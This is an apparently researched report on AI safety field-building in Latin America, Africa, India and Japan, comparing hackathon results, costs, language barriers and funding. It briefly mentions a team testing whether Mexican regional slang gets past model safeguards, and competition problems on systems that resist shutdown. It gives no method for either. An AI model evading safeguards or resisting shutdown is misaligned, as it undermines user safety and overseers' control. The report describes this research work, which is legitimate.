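Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported the event, according to *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's announcement for Bengaluru. Apart covered the prizes, judging and online platform centrally and helped with local costs, paying about $3,030 of the $3,430 spent in Bogotá, for example. So the money again came from an American donor, though not from Coefficient Giving. A hackathon is cheap compared with a camp. In late 2025 Apart told donors that about $12,500 would pay for a new hackathon with more than 300 participants.

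### Bogotá: 179 applicants and one organiser

The main organiser in Bogotá was a political scientist with a full-time job who had never attended a hackathon and had six weeks to prepare. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built a bilingual website, found WhatsApp groups for Colombian technologists and drafted messages to them. The organiser also sent automated emails to about 50 professors. LinkedIn advertisements cost about $180 and brought in one application.

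In all, 179 people applied for about 40 places. The organiser accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 came on the first day. Of these, 25 submitted a report. The weekend cost about $104 per attendee, not counting the organiser's unpaid time.

A typical ML4Good camp drew about as many applicants as the Bogotá hackathon, but from a region of about 20 countries, while Bogotá's came mostly from one. A weekend is a much smaller commitment than a ten-day camp, so the two figures don't measure the same level of interest. But applicants in Bogotá had to name a problem they wanted to work on and describe how they would begin, which probably put off some people who were only curious.

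In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the organiser argues that the main constraint was organiser time rather than talent or money, because all outreach and mentoring had to be done on nights and weekends. Participants wanted to continue afterwards, but a part-time volunteer could not give them enough support.

This still fits the supply-side explanation, because money can pay for an organiser's time. BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a full-time post. At that rate, six weeks of work would have cost $4,500, more than all other expenses combined, and would have raised the cost per person from $104 to about $240. The Bogotá budget covered food and a house but not a salary. The organiser offered to do the work full time if somebody would fund it.

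Bogotá was also short of experienced researchers. Its governance mentors attended in person, but its strongest technical mentors were available only online, and the technical teams said they needed more in-person help. The organiser said this was because Colombia's best technical safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad. One would expect this if a lack of local jobs sends people overseas, and their absence makes the next group of beginners harder to train.

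The claim that Colombia had plenty of talent is plausible, but the evidence comes from a selected group, because the organiser gave priority to applicants who already knew something about AI safety. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work in the field and only two had no exposure to it. Apart had also reserved three of its six prizes for Latin America, so winning two of them doesn't prove that the Bogotá teams beat everyone in Asia and Africa. Bogotá also did well in the ranking of all 216 reports, which is better evidence.

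One of the winning Bogotá projects collected data on attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. The other examined which steps in a language model's written reasoning lead to socially biased answers. Neither project was about extinction. The organisers of the Latin American sites had jointly chosen four broad tracks, including responsible AI and governance, so people who cared mainly about present harms could take part without changing their priorities. Fewer people might have come if the only track had been loss of control, as the cultural explanation predicts, but nobody held such an event for comparison.

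### Mexico and the use of Spanish

Mexico had sites in Mérida and Guadalajara. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended, three of them online. The events cost only about $35 per person because universities and the state government of Jalisco lent venues. Six volunteer organisers spent about three months preparing, so Mexico relied on unpaid time even more than Bogotá did.

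Most of the Mexican participants came from two partner universities. None had published or done research on AI safety, and only a few had informal experience of the subject. The hackathon took place two years after the ITAM fellowship and more than three years after the residency in Mexico City, but neither programme had worked much with students in Mérida or Guadalajara. Many participants arrived expecting to build a product. This became clear in a three-hour practice session on the first day, and mentors then helped them turn their ideas into research questions.

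The organisers ran the weekend mainly in Spanish, with support in English. They believe this "removed a real participation barrier", and that having local organisers also made a real difference.

The organisers talked to the participants, so they were well placed to notice a language barrier. But they didn't run a similar event in English, so they can't say how many people came because this one was in Spanish. Nearly all the students were new to AI safety, although free online courses in the field had been open to them for years. English may have kept them away from those courses, or nobody may have told them the courses existed. A lecturer who recommended an event in English might have recruited many of the same people.

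To separate these possibilities, AI Safety México could offer a workshop in Spanish to some randomly chosen classes and in English to others. It would also need to ask how well the students read English, since even fluent readers may prefer a workshop in their own language.

Spanish was useful for the research as well. One Mexican team tested whether regional slang could get past a model's safeguards, and another worked on speech recognition for different dialects. Researchers in Berkeley who don't speak Mexican Spanish would find such weaknesses hard to spot, so a background outside the English-speaking world is an advantage for this kind of project.

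The Mexican reports ranked below average. Of the 19, one was in the top fifth of the worldwide ranking, compared with about four for an average group of that size, and four were in the top half, compared with nine or ten. That isn't surprising for beginners, and it is consistent with the organisers' view of Spanish. If using the local language draws in people who know nothing about the field, it will raise attendance and may well lower the average score.

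### A Chilean event in February 2023

Students at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had held a similar event more than three years earlier. They called it a "Thinkathon" to attract people who didn't program, and wrote the problems in Spanish. They used mentors from abroad because they knew few Chileans with experience of AI safety. Forty people came in person and ten joined online, and they submitted 13 proposals.

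In a survey that 26 people answered afterwards, 76 per cent said they had not heard of AI safety before the event. More than half of the participants were about to start their first year of university. So events in Spanish were reaching newcomers in Latin America well before 2026, although the Chilean organisers didn't test the effect of language either.

The event took place during the funding crisis that followed FTX's collapse. The Chileans spent about $20 per person on food, found free venues at short notice and got most of the prize money from student organisations. A lack of large grants therefore doesn't explain why nobody had done this before, but a lack of organisers might, since the group had only just formed.

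Chile also provides some evidence against the cultural explanation. The organisers offered two problems about advanced AI from an international competition. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. The other was how to build a system that doesn't resist being switched off. They also offered easier problems, including some suited to students of policy or psychology. About 77 per cent of the teams began with one of the two competition problems, and the organisers found it surprisingly easy to discuss the field's concerns with everyone. The participants had chosen to spend a weekend on AI, so they may have been more receptive than other Chilean students. Most of the teams that chose the hard problems soon got stuck, which suggests they lacked training rather than interest.

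Participants also reported being more interested in working on AI safety after the event than before it. The rise was statistically significant and moderate in size, but the organisers asked about both levels of interest only afterwards. People who had just enjoyed a free weekend may have underestimated their earlier interest or wanted to please the hosts, and the organisers acknowledged that they couldn't easily correct for such effects. It would have been better to ask about initial interest before the event.

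The organisers were also slow to follow up, opening applications late for an introductory course to which they had hoped to recruit students. Although the first event was successful, none of the 17 sites in June 2026 was in Chile. The group may still have been active.

### How the sites compared

The Bogotá organiser published how many reports came from each city and how many of those reached the top fifth of Apart's ranking. Grouping the cities by region gives the following totals.

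| Region | Sites | Reports | In the top fifth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 7 | 45 | 14 | 31% |
| Vietnam | 3 | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Africa | 5 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| India | 2 | 35 | 4 | 11% |

Of the 62 reports from the Latin American and Vietnamese sites, 20 (32 per cent) were in the top fifth, compared with 10 of the 67 (15 per cent) from the Indian and African sites. English is the main language of higher education at the Indian and African sites, but not at the others. If weak English were a serious handicap for people who had already joined, one would expect the Indian and African sites to have had the higher share.

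If region made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. Much of the gap comes from Bogotá, which had six of the 20 successful reports. Without Bogotá, the share for Latin America and Vietnam falls to 27 per cent, and chance would produce the remaining gap perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat each report as independent, but teams at the same site shared mentors, a venue and an organiser. The comparison is really between 17 sites, two of which had only one report each.

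Differences in selection could also explain the gap. Bogotá accepted about a third of its applicants and favoured those with experience. Bengaluru invited anyone interested to register, and 81 people did. The Lusaka site welcomed "curious minds", according to Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka*. If Bogotá had admitted everyone and received 33 reports instead of 11, and none of the extra 22 had done well, the share of its reports in the top fifth would have fallen from 55 per cent to 18, close to the Indian and African average.

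But selection was not always stricter in Latin America. The New Delhi site required the host's approval, according to its page, Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, yet only two of New Delhi's 21 reports were in the top fifth. Approval may have meant a careful review at one site and little more than a check on numbers at another.

Judging standards may also have differed between regions. Apart had one ranking, but according to the Bengaluru announcement, reviewers would come from organisations in the participants' own region. If Latin American judges gave higher marks than Indian judges for work of the same quality, Latin American reports would rank higher. Apart could check for this by having some judges score reports from every region without knowing where each report came from.

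Conditions also varied between sites. The site in Da Nang, Vietnam, offered free computing time, according to Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, while participants in Bogotá paid for their own and struggled with poor internet. The Johannesburg site had its own theme, the harms most likely to occur where Africans use AI, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. Some Vietnamese participants may have had more practice, since Hanoi AI Safety Network had already counted eight hackathon projects and four research fellows at Apart by mid-2025. But only one of Hanoi's five reports was in the top fifth, compared with four of 11 from Ho Chi Minh City, so earlier experience doesn't explain the Vietnamese results very well.

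The locations are also unreliable because, except for Bogotá, the table uses what teams wrote on their forms. Mexico's organisers counted 19 reports, while the table has 14 from Mérida and Guadalajara. The three people who took part online can't account for all five missing reports. Some teams may have named a nearby town or only the country. The missing reports hardly affect the comparison, since Mexico's organisers list only one project in the top fifth and the table already includes it. Adding the five missing reports would reduce the Latin American and Vietnamese share from 32 to 30 per cent.

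Even if the scores were perfectly comparable, these results would not show that language is irrelevant, because the ranking covers only people who took part. The language and network explanation is mostly about who takes part in the first place. A student in Cali who never learned about AI safety because she reads little English isn't counted in Colombia's average. AI translation had also improved a great deal by 2026, so English may have been a bigger obstacle in 2022 than it was at this event.

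### Teams outside the 17 cities

Another 87 reports came from people who gave a location outside the 17 cities. About 13 of these (15 per cent) were in the top fifth, compared with 30 of the 129 (23 per cent) from the host cities. But teams from elsewhere wrote roughly 12 of the 22 reports in the top tenth and won four of the six prizes, including the only one for Africa and both for Asia and the Pacific.

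A local site may therefore help an average team more than an excellent one. People who can already do research may need only a deadline and an internet connection, while beginners benefit from a mentor in the room. The figures can't confirm this, because some teams at a site may have given a different location, and people who join online without local encouragement are probably more experienced to begin with. But funders shouldn't assume that a country's best researchers are the ones who come to its local events.

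### English-speaking Africa

South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe help to show whether people also lacked opportunities where English was not a barrier. Like India, these countries are mixed cases, but their universities teach mainly in English, so a computer science student there can usually read a safety paper without a translation.

The five African sites, which had English-speaking students, produced 32 reports and the seven Latin American sites produced 45, or about 6.4 per site in both regions. If English were the main barrier, the African sites should have produced many more per site. But the averages don't account for limits on space, and Bogotá turned away about two thirds of its applicants.

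Cape Town had also hosted Apart hackathons before. According to its listing, 13 people went to *AISSA x Apart* in November 2025. AI Safety South Africa recorded two participants at the next one, which began on 30 January 2026. In June, the city produced 14 reports, which would mean roughly 30 to 40 participants at two or three people per team. The local organiser and the language were the same, but the theme, the prizes and probably the amount of publicity had changed. Since turnout in Cape Town could change so much in five months, a poor turnout in Lima or Jakarta wouldn't be good evidence that people there dislike AI safety or can't follow it in English.

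A three-month fellowship that ended in Cape Town in April 2026 provides better evidence of unmet demand. It covered cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 won a place, which means around 1,000 people applied for the ten places. That acceptance rate is low even for this field, where many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent.

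Most of those applicants may not have been African. The ten fellows came from eight countries, including China, Brazil, Switzerland and the United States, and the mentors included researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT. A similar fellowship almost anywhere would attract applications from around the world. But even if only a tenth of the applicants were African, that would have been about 100 people for ten places. The organisers could clarify how many were African by publishing the number of applicants from each country.

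Although English is widely used in Cape Town, the city had too few places for everyone who wanted to do this work, and it had no large research community before the recent programmes arrived. This supports the explanation that South Africa produced few researchers because it had few programmes. Language may still have been an additional barrier in Colombia or Mexico, where students may have lacked both programmes and material they could easily read.

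AI safety work in Africa has also received public money. In September 2025 the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched a hub for AI safety, peace and security (TechAfrica News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025). The Global Center on AI Governance describes a multi-year grant supported by Canadian and British development funders. Latin America seems to have no public grant of this kind for AI safety. If Cape Town's research community grows faster than Bogotá's over the next few years, secure funding may explain the difference better than English does.

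### What happened after the weekend

Of the 16 people in Bogotá who answered Apart's survey after the event, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety work and nine were continuing their project or starting something related. The organiser advised taking the figure of 14 "with a pinch of salt". Seventeen of the 33 people who came on the first day didn't reply, and they were probably less enthusiastic. If none of them were trying to move into the field, the share would fall from 88 to 42 per cent, which would still be high for a single weekend.

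Few hackathon participants have gone on to jobs in the field. By November 2025, Apart had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 105 research fellows and 30 job placements, or about six placements per 1,000 participants. If the June reports had two or three authors each, roughly 540 people wrote them, and at the same rate about three of them would get jobs across all the sites. Apart thinks its count of job placements is too low, because it kept little data on participants at local sites and the organisers there had told it of other career changes.

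The later stages of training are also much more expensive than the first. Apart estimated that it cost about $1,000 to help one person develop a hackathon idea into a research proposal, and $5,000 to support a fellow through to a conference paper. The $5,000 is nearly 50 times the cost per person in Bogotá. Apart said in 2025 that it already had more qualified applicants than it could support. More hackathons without more fellowships would therefore mostly increase the number of applicants waiting for support.

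A few people have continued since the hackathon. Apart accepted a Mexican project on national sovereignty and AI regulation into its fellowship. In Bogotá, the organiser arranged individual meetings and a picnic, and was discussing a research group on AI control, which develops ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if the system is trying to cause harm. Three Mexican research centres and the Jalisco government have shown interest in further work. The Colombian and Mexican accounts date from July and August 2026, too soon after the event for many participants to have changed jobs.

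Akash Kundu, one of the Cape Town fellows, now works at Apart, according to Apart Research's *About*. He already had more than two years' experience of safety research and had been first author of a paper at a leading conference, so he might have found a similar job without the fellowship. Sprejer of BAISH leads Apart's fellowship programme, so participants from Latin America can now apply to a programme run by someone who built a safety group in the region.

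Apart Research will hold its next hackathon, the *Agent Attribution Hackathon*, online from 11 to 13 December 2026. Participants give their location when they sign up, so Apart could check how many of the June participants return when there is no local event to attend. The Bogotá organiser has the names of about 120 people who were turned away, and could run an even better test by comparing their later careers with those of the people who got a place.

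## India: a large English-speaking technical workforce with few local programmes

India seems to have produced very few AI safety researchers before any programme opened there, even though Indian engineers study in English and many use it at work every day. The fact that the field's texts and discussions are in English therefore can't be the whole explanation.

India is less useful for testing the other half of the language and network explanation, the role of personal contacts in a few cities, because an engineer in Pune probably had no more of those contacts than one in São Paulo. Also, only a minority of Indians read English easily, though in a country of 1.4 billion that is still a great many people.

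### Before 2023

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 1.4 per cent of effective altruists lived in India and China combined, the same share as in Sweden. If only one Indian in 20 read English well enough to follow the movement's debates, that would still be about 70 million people, seven times the population of Sweden. Even if everyone in the combined figure lived in India, these English readers would have joined at no more than a seventh of the Swedish rate.

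There is less data on AI safety itself. The online ML Safety Scholars course in 2022 had only two listed participants from India, and BlueDot Impact doesn't seem to have published how many people on its online course that year were Indian.

The simplest supply-side explanation also does not easily account for such low numbers, since anyone with an internet connection could apply to these courses. But students have to hear of a course before they can apply, and online courses often recruit through local groups. India had few such groups.

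Some Indians found the field early. In 2013, Ankur Pandey, a software entrepreneur, went to an event held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. According to *AI Safety for Builders Hackathon*, his proposal for a new programme, he became far more seriously involved only about 12 years later. He may have been waiting for something to join, or busy with his companies.

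### Courses, retreats and a fellowship

The first sustained effort was for effective altruism in general. The INI team, a small group of Indian organisers, worked on it full time from February 2022 to January 2023 and later described what it learned in *What 300 conversations taught us about community building in India*.

AI safety courses followed at the universities. In August 2023, students at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi, one of the country's most selective engineering universities, planned an eight-week reading group. AISCF IIT Delhi's announcement, *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship*, lists separate groups for beginners and for people with research experience. BlueDot supplied advice and a syllabus, which began with artificial general intelligence and went on to how trained systems can acquire the wrong goals. Unlike the founders of BAISH in Buenos Aires, the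 Delhi students didn't soften the subject, so their application numbers would be a useful test of its appeal to Indians.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, granted only $7,000 for a course called "Responsible and Safe AI Systems", according to its *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course*. *Safe AI*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, lists it as a joint course with IIIT Hyderabad. The centre also lists a summer school and research on subjects from fairness to human oversight of systems that learn by trial and error.

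The most generous programme opened in Bangalore in June 2024. Axiom Futures, a group set up with help from Impact Academy, offered Indian students and professionals a two-month, full-time research fellowship with mentors from leading safety organisations. Fellows received a stipend, housing, an office and a week in London. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* announced an online course for the same summer, mainly for Indians at home and abroad.

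AI Safety India planned a free ten-week online course from 1 June 2025, open to people anywhere. Its director, Aditya Raj, had taken courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Hungary, so foreign online courses had reached at least one Indian who went on to organise his own. He hoped for more than 100 participants and asked for at least $6,710 in a funding appeal, *Fundamentals of Safe AI* (adityaraj), but raised nothing.

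That doesn't prove donors had no interest in India. About $6,000 of the minimum was for software subscriptions, including two video-call services, and a donor might reasonably have thought that volunteers could teach the course with free tools. Raj also planned an in-person research fellowship as a second phase.

Later that June, 15 people spent a week at a retreat in Ooty, a hill town in southern India. According to *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0*, the organisers interviewed every applicant by video before choosing participants. The week included an introduction to machine learning, a forecasting workshop, a debate about how soon superintelligence might arrive, yoga and hiking. Some newcomers felt overwhelmed, while more experienced participants had to sit through explanations of the basics. In a city with several programmes, an organiser could send these two groups to different events.

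By 2026 India had enough AI safety organisations to hold an online meeting, and on 4 February BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* brought organisers and researchers together for short talks about their work. Secure AI Futures Lab, a Delhi group that had helped run the city's June hackathon, then held a longer competition of its own, the *India Agentic AI Security Hackathon*. It ran from August to October, with in-person days in Delhi and Bangalore, and focused on the risks of AI agents in India's public digital systems.

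| Start | Activity | Who paid | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | IIT Delhi reading group | Free to students; BlueDot gave support | 24 to 30 places planned |
| June 2024 | Axiom Futures fellowship | Funder not named | Number not given |
| June 2024 | Axiom Futures online course | Funder not named | Number not given |
| June 2025 | AI Safety India online course | Volunteers; appeal raised $0 | More than 100 hoped for |
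| June 2025 | Ooty retreat | Participants, about $35 each | 25 applied, 15 selected |
| February 2026 | Online meeting of Indian groups | Hosted by BlueDot | 107 signed up |
| August 2026 | Secure AI Futures Lab hackathon | Funder not named | 373 listed as attending |

A few people also worked as organisers or researchers between these events. Aditya Prasad describes himself as AI alignment coordinator for India, on a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity. In Delhi, two researchers started a small laboratory, Redarc Labs, and taught a group of six. Their funding proposal, *Grant to establish an AI safety lab and fellowship from India*, had attracted no offers of funding, though a donor had promised $800 for another of their projects. Both men had won places in the MARS fellowship, and they were doing internships to pay for some of their research.

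The Indian grants with known amounts are tiny compared with the $1.34 million that Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp and the ITAM fellowship. Axiom Futures must have spent much more than the others, and some grants may be unannounced. Still, India looks more like a country that received little money than one where money arrived and people stayed away. It is therefore a better test of the language explanation than of the supply-side one.

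### What the Indian government pays for

More Indians may work on AI safety, as the government defines it, than these programmes suggest. Officials at IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited proposals for "safe and trusted AI" projects. They received more than 400 and chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. The Ooty retreat, by comparison, had 25 applicants.

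Three of the winning projects detect deepfakes, which are faked recordings or images of real people. The others measure gender bias in language models for farming and test AI systems for security weaknesses (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Only the security testing is close to what most American AI safety funders support, and none of the projects is about losing control of AI.

The government chose the themes, which IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* lists as including watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. A professor who worried about loss of control would have had to fit the idea under risk assessment or stress testing, or look for money elsewhere. The 400 proposals show that Indian teams will work on safety when somebody funds it. They are weak evidence of which risks those teams would choose to study, so they don't show that Indian researchers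 care about deepfakes and not about loss of control.

### The 2026 summit in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The first meeting focused on severe risks from the most advanced models. The Indian summit gave much more attention to using AI for development, and some Western journalists concluded that it had sidelined safety.

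Indian officials and some government critics worried about Indian democracy could both be unenthusiastic about AI safety, for different reasons. In the week of the summit, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) described the country's approach as putting innovation ahead of restraint. The same month, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) called existential risk speculative and repeated the common complaint that the field neglects present harms.

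Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejected the charge. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he estimated that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with safety and related matters. His group also produced a guidance note on AI governance that 22 countries endorsed, and a plan for a shared collection of safety tests suited to poorer countries.

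The 60 per cent figure only weakly supports his case, because he included sessions on access to AI and on cooperation between countries. A session on getting chatbots into village clinics could count towards it. The collection of tests also had no budget for development work. Counting the sessions on loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks in the summit's programme could settle part of this dispute.

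His argument about framing is stronger. He said AI might improve health care and schooling for hundreds of millions of people, so it would be wrong to open the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". On this view, Indians can take safety seriously while refusing to start with extinction, and an organiser who began by discussing hospitals and worked up to loss of control might succeed.

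Ravindran was probably exaggerating for effect when he put the risk at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, but the figure still suggests a deep disagreement with the many AI safety researchers who would put it thousands of times higher. He also doubted that AI would be ready to act independently in his lifetime. Someone in Berkeley who held both views wouldn't work on loss of control either. The disagreement is about how AI will develop, and evidence could change it, so it is a poor example of cultural rejection.

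He also did not dismiss severe risks altogether. He was alarmed by new models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, and he recommended an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers severe risks at length. When the interviewer asked which risk deserved more attention, he chose people's emotional dependence on AI. He added that there were enough researchers to study such problems without waiting for others to deal with existential risk first.

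Other Indian institutions were closer to the field's usual concerns. *India's AI Gambit*, from the strategic affairs think tank NatStrat, warns that terrorists could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, and notes scientists' worry that future models may be hard to control. The government's guidelines recommend a national AI safety institute. *Operationalising AI Safety*, a report by lawyers at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, treats safety as a social as well as a technical question, with a system's safety depending partly on the languages and infrastructure around it.

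This looks more like a broader definition of safety than a rejection of it, though loss of control was clearly a low official priority. The AI safety field may be partly responsible. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, told Transformer in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that AI safety had historically done a poor job of including the Global South.

Officials' views at a summit are also a poor guide to what a 23-year-old programmer thinks. The people at Ooty talked mostly about gradual disempowerment, and in one discussion they compared it to how English, fast food and the internet were already crowding out smaller cultures. They weren't typical, since they had chosen to spend a week on AI risk, but they had found a version of the field's concerns that made sense to them in India.

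Secure AI Futures Lab has focused more on local concerns. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Sovereignty Workshop* at the summit was about how far a country's control over its AI depends on its chips. The lab's autumn hackathon attracted far more sign-ups than the June event in Bangalore, which had 81. This fits the cultural explanation, but the autumn event also lasted three months, had two sites and accepted online entries, so it would probably have attracted more people under any title.

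### Salaries, families and emigration

The INI team's conversations, mostly with people aged 18 to 35, point to more ordinary obstacles. Many expected to support their parents in retirement or help younger siblings. They became discouraged when months went by without visible progress while their friends were promoted. The team advises anyone who wants an unconventional career of this kind to have enough money to live on for two years.

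High pay in ordinary software work can't be the full reason, because programmers earn even more in San Francisco, where AI safety is relatively popular. The gap between a software job and the best safety job an engineer can get matters more. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to join a safety team at a large AI company with little or no loss of income, while an engineer in Bangalore with an offer from a bank may have only a two-month fellowship as the alternative. Much of what looks like family pressure could therefore be a shortage of permanent safety jobs, which donors could help fix.

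Training is another limit. The INI team found that Indians missed real opportunities because they lacked research training. India has a very large number of programmers, but writing reliable software for a client is different from designing an experiment, and far fewer are ready for a research fellowship than the size of the workforce suggests. A short introductory course provides little of the research training they need.

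Redarc's founders write that most fellowships are in London or Berkeley and are often hard for Indian students to reach, but they don't say whether this is because of visas, cost or competition. Axiom Futures paid for its fellows to visit London, presumably because its organisers thought the fellows needed to meet people there.

Many of the strongest candidates leave India, often for graduate study, before a local programme could find them. Most of the Indian effective altruists in the 2022 survey already lived abroad. One of Axiom's research managers graduated from IIT Bombay in 2022 and works for FAR AI, a safety organisation based in California.

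Programmes can also lead researchers to leave India. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* announces three to six months of funded, in-person research at leading safety organisations, with the possibility of staying on. This would be an excellent opportunity for a graduate in Chennai, but if it went well, the new researcher would quite possibly no longer live in India.

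### Whether participation rose

More Indians take part in AI safety events than in 2022. The Delhi students planned for at most 30 people in 2023, while the largest event of 2026 listed 373. In June 2026, teams in New Delhi and Bangalore wrote 35 reports in a single weekend. Some full-time work is now available too, as Secure AI Futures Lab has advertised a job running its events and communications.

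Nobody has published a count of Indian AI safety researchers for 2022 or any year since, so it is unknown whether their number has risen, let alone kept pace with the field. The attendance figures are a poor substitute because the same enthusiasts may appear in several of them.

The organisers are partly to blame for the missing figures, but collecting them is hard. The INI team reports sending at least five to ten reminders for each survey and still getting very few responses. Looking people up would be easier. Axiom's first fellows should have finished around August 2024. With a list of their names, anyone could find out in an afternoon how many now work on AI safety and how many of those live in India.

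## Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia

Japan and South Korea have the research money that India's programmes lacked, but fewer of their scientists work comfortably in English. The South Korean government planned to spend 35.3 trillion won (about $25 billion) on research and development in 2026, including 2.3 trillion won on AI, according to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025). Both countries also have strong universities, so a general lack of resources can't explain why they have produced so few AI safety researchers.

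A lack of posts and grants for safety in particular could still explain why there are so few researchers. A computer scientist in Seoul might run a large laboratory but have no money she is allowed to spend on studying loss of control. If this narrower supply-side explanation is right, people will appear when somebody pays for that work, and bigger general AI budgets will make little difference.

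### AI Safety Tokyo and the conferences

Blaine Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, started AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. At the time, he knew of nobody else in Japan who wanted to work on AI safety. He paid for the group himself because visa problems kept him from seeking grants. It held 47 weekly study sessions in its first year. About seven people came to a typical session, and 52 came at least once, including staff from Google, RIKEN (a state research institute) and the University of Tokyo.

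Another 54 people had come by 2025, but average attendance was still seven. The group was finding new people about as fast as it lost old ones, even after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, and the group now meets monthly.

Rogers said the first year had changed the plans of at least four mid-career professionals. One was working closely with a new Japanese safety organisation, another was starting one, and two were still looking into jobs or research. Many regular members wanted a career in safety but couldn't find good openings in Japan. They were also older than the students at most bootcamps and cared more about job security, so a six-month grant would have appealed to them less.

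Tokyo also hosted three conferences. Conjecture, a British AI company, and Araya, a Japanese company working on AI and neuroscience, held the first in March 2023 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* gives the attendance. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research organised the Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS) in 2024 and again in 2025. AI Safety Tokyo's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* describes the 2024 conference, and the event page for the 2025 conference listed 169 people as attending.

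| Conference | Attendance in person | Japanese participation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 48 | 27 people from Japan |
| April 2024 | 105 | 20 per cent native Japanese speakers |
| April 2025 | 169 listed | Not published |

Twenty per cent of 105 is 21 people, so the number of Japanese attendees may have fallen between 2023 and 2024 even though total attendance more than doubled. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the 27 may have been foreigners living in Japan, and the first conference turned people away when it was full.

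The two events also recruited differently. In 2023 Araya invited the Japanese guests from laboratories it knew. In 2024 the organisers translated their website and press releases into Japanese and wrote to many universities. A personal invitation from a respected Japanese company may have worked better than a translated website, which would fit the network part of the language and network explanation.

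Most of the 105 people at the 2024 conference lived in Japan, and most were not Japanese nationals. The organisers put migrants at about 2 per cent of the country's population. If just over half of the attendees lived in Japan, at least 32 were foreign residents, and a foreign resident was about 75 times as likely to attend as a Japanese person. Foreigners in Tokyo include many software engineers at international companies, so a fair comparison would look only at people in similar jobs, although differences in jobs would have to explain a very large gap.

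The talks were in English because simultaneous translation cost too much. Attendees with weaker English found them harder to follow but were about as satisfied with the event as the others. The organisers suggested that Japanese turnout was low either because people who would not enjoy a conference in English had stayed away or because Westerners were more interested in AI safety. Their survey covered only people who came, so it can't show which explanation is right. They could have found out more by repeating a few talks in Japanese on another day and counting who signed up.

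Japanese participation is more evident in the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which grew out of the 2023 conference. Its directors included Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya, and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo. Takahashi (2024) reported about 100 active members in its online workspace that June, as well as study groups on interpretability and AI governance. One Japanese supporter, Kadoi, wrote about ALIGN's launch on the forum LessWrong with the help of the translation program DeepL. Translation software now lets people who can't write fluent English take part in the field's discussions, but they first have to learn that those discussions exist.

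TAIS moved from Tokyo to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* attributes the move partly to a shortage of funded organisations in Tokyo that could have kept it there.

### Sixty unpaid researchers and a $56 million institute

Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours in 2026 collecting figures on Japan's AI safety groups. Those outside government had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid posts between them. Shiba AI Lab had about 35 researchers and almost no budget, but had presented work at two of the leading machine-learning conferences. About 25 other people did research independently. Volunteers had held about 80 events in a year.

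These figures fit the narrower supply-side explanation well. About 60 people were already doing research for little or no pay, so they must have been interested in the subject and able to follow it. People close to Koskinen had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and the only successful ones were for tiny sums to hire venues.

However, Koskinen doesn't give the researchers' nationalities, and some were probably foreigners. Koskinen knew roughly a dozen people who had come to Japan from abroad, worked on AI safety for about six months, failed to find funding and left the field. The true number could be two to four times as high. If visitors like these make up much of the 60, the figures reflect Tokyo's appeal to foreign researchers more than interest among the Japanese.

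Koskinen was also appealing for $2.1 million to raise the number of full-time posts from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. That is about $51,000 for each new post, less than the $60,000 a year that Koskinen gives as the cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan. The money would probably pay for fewer people than Koskinen planned, although each would still cost roughly half as much as in the United States.

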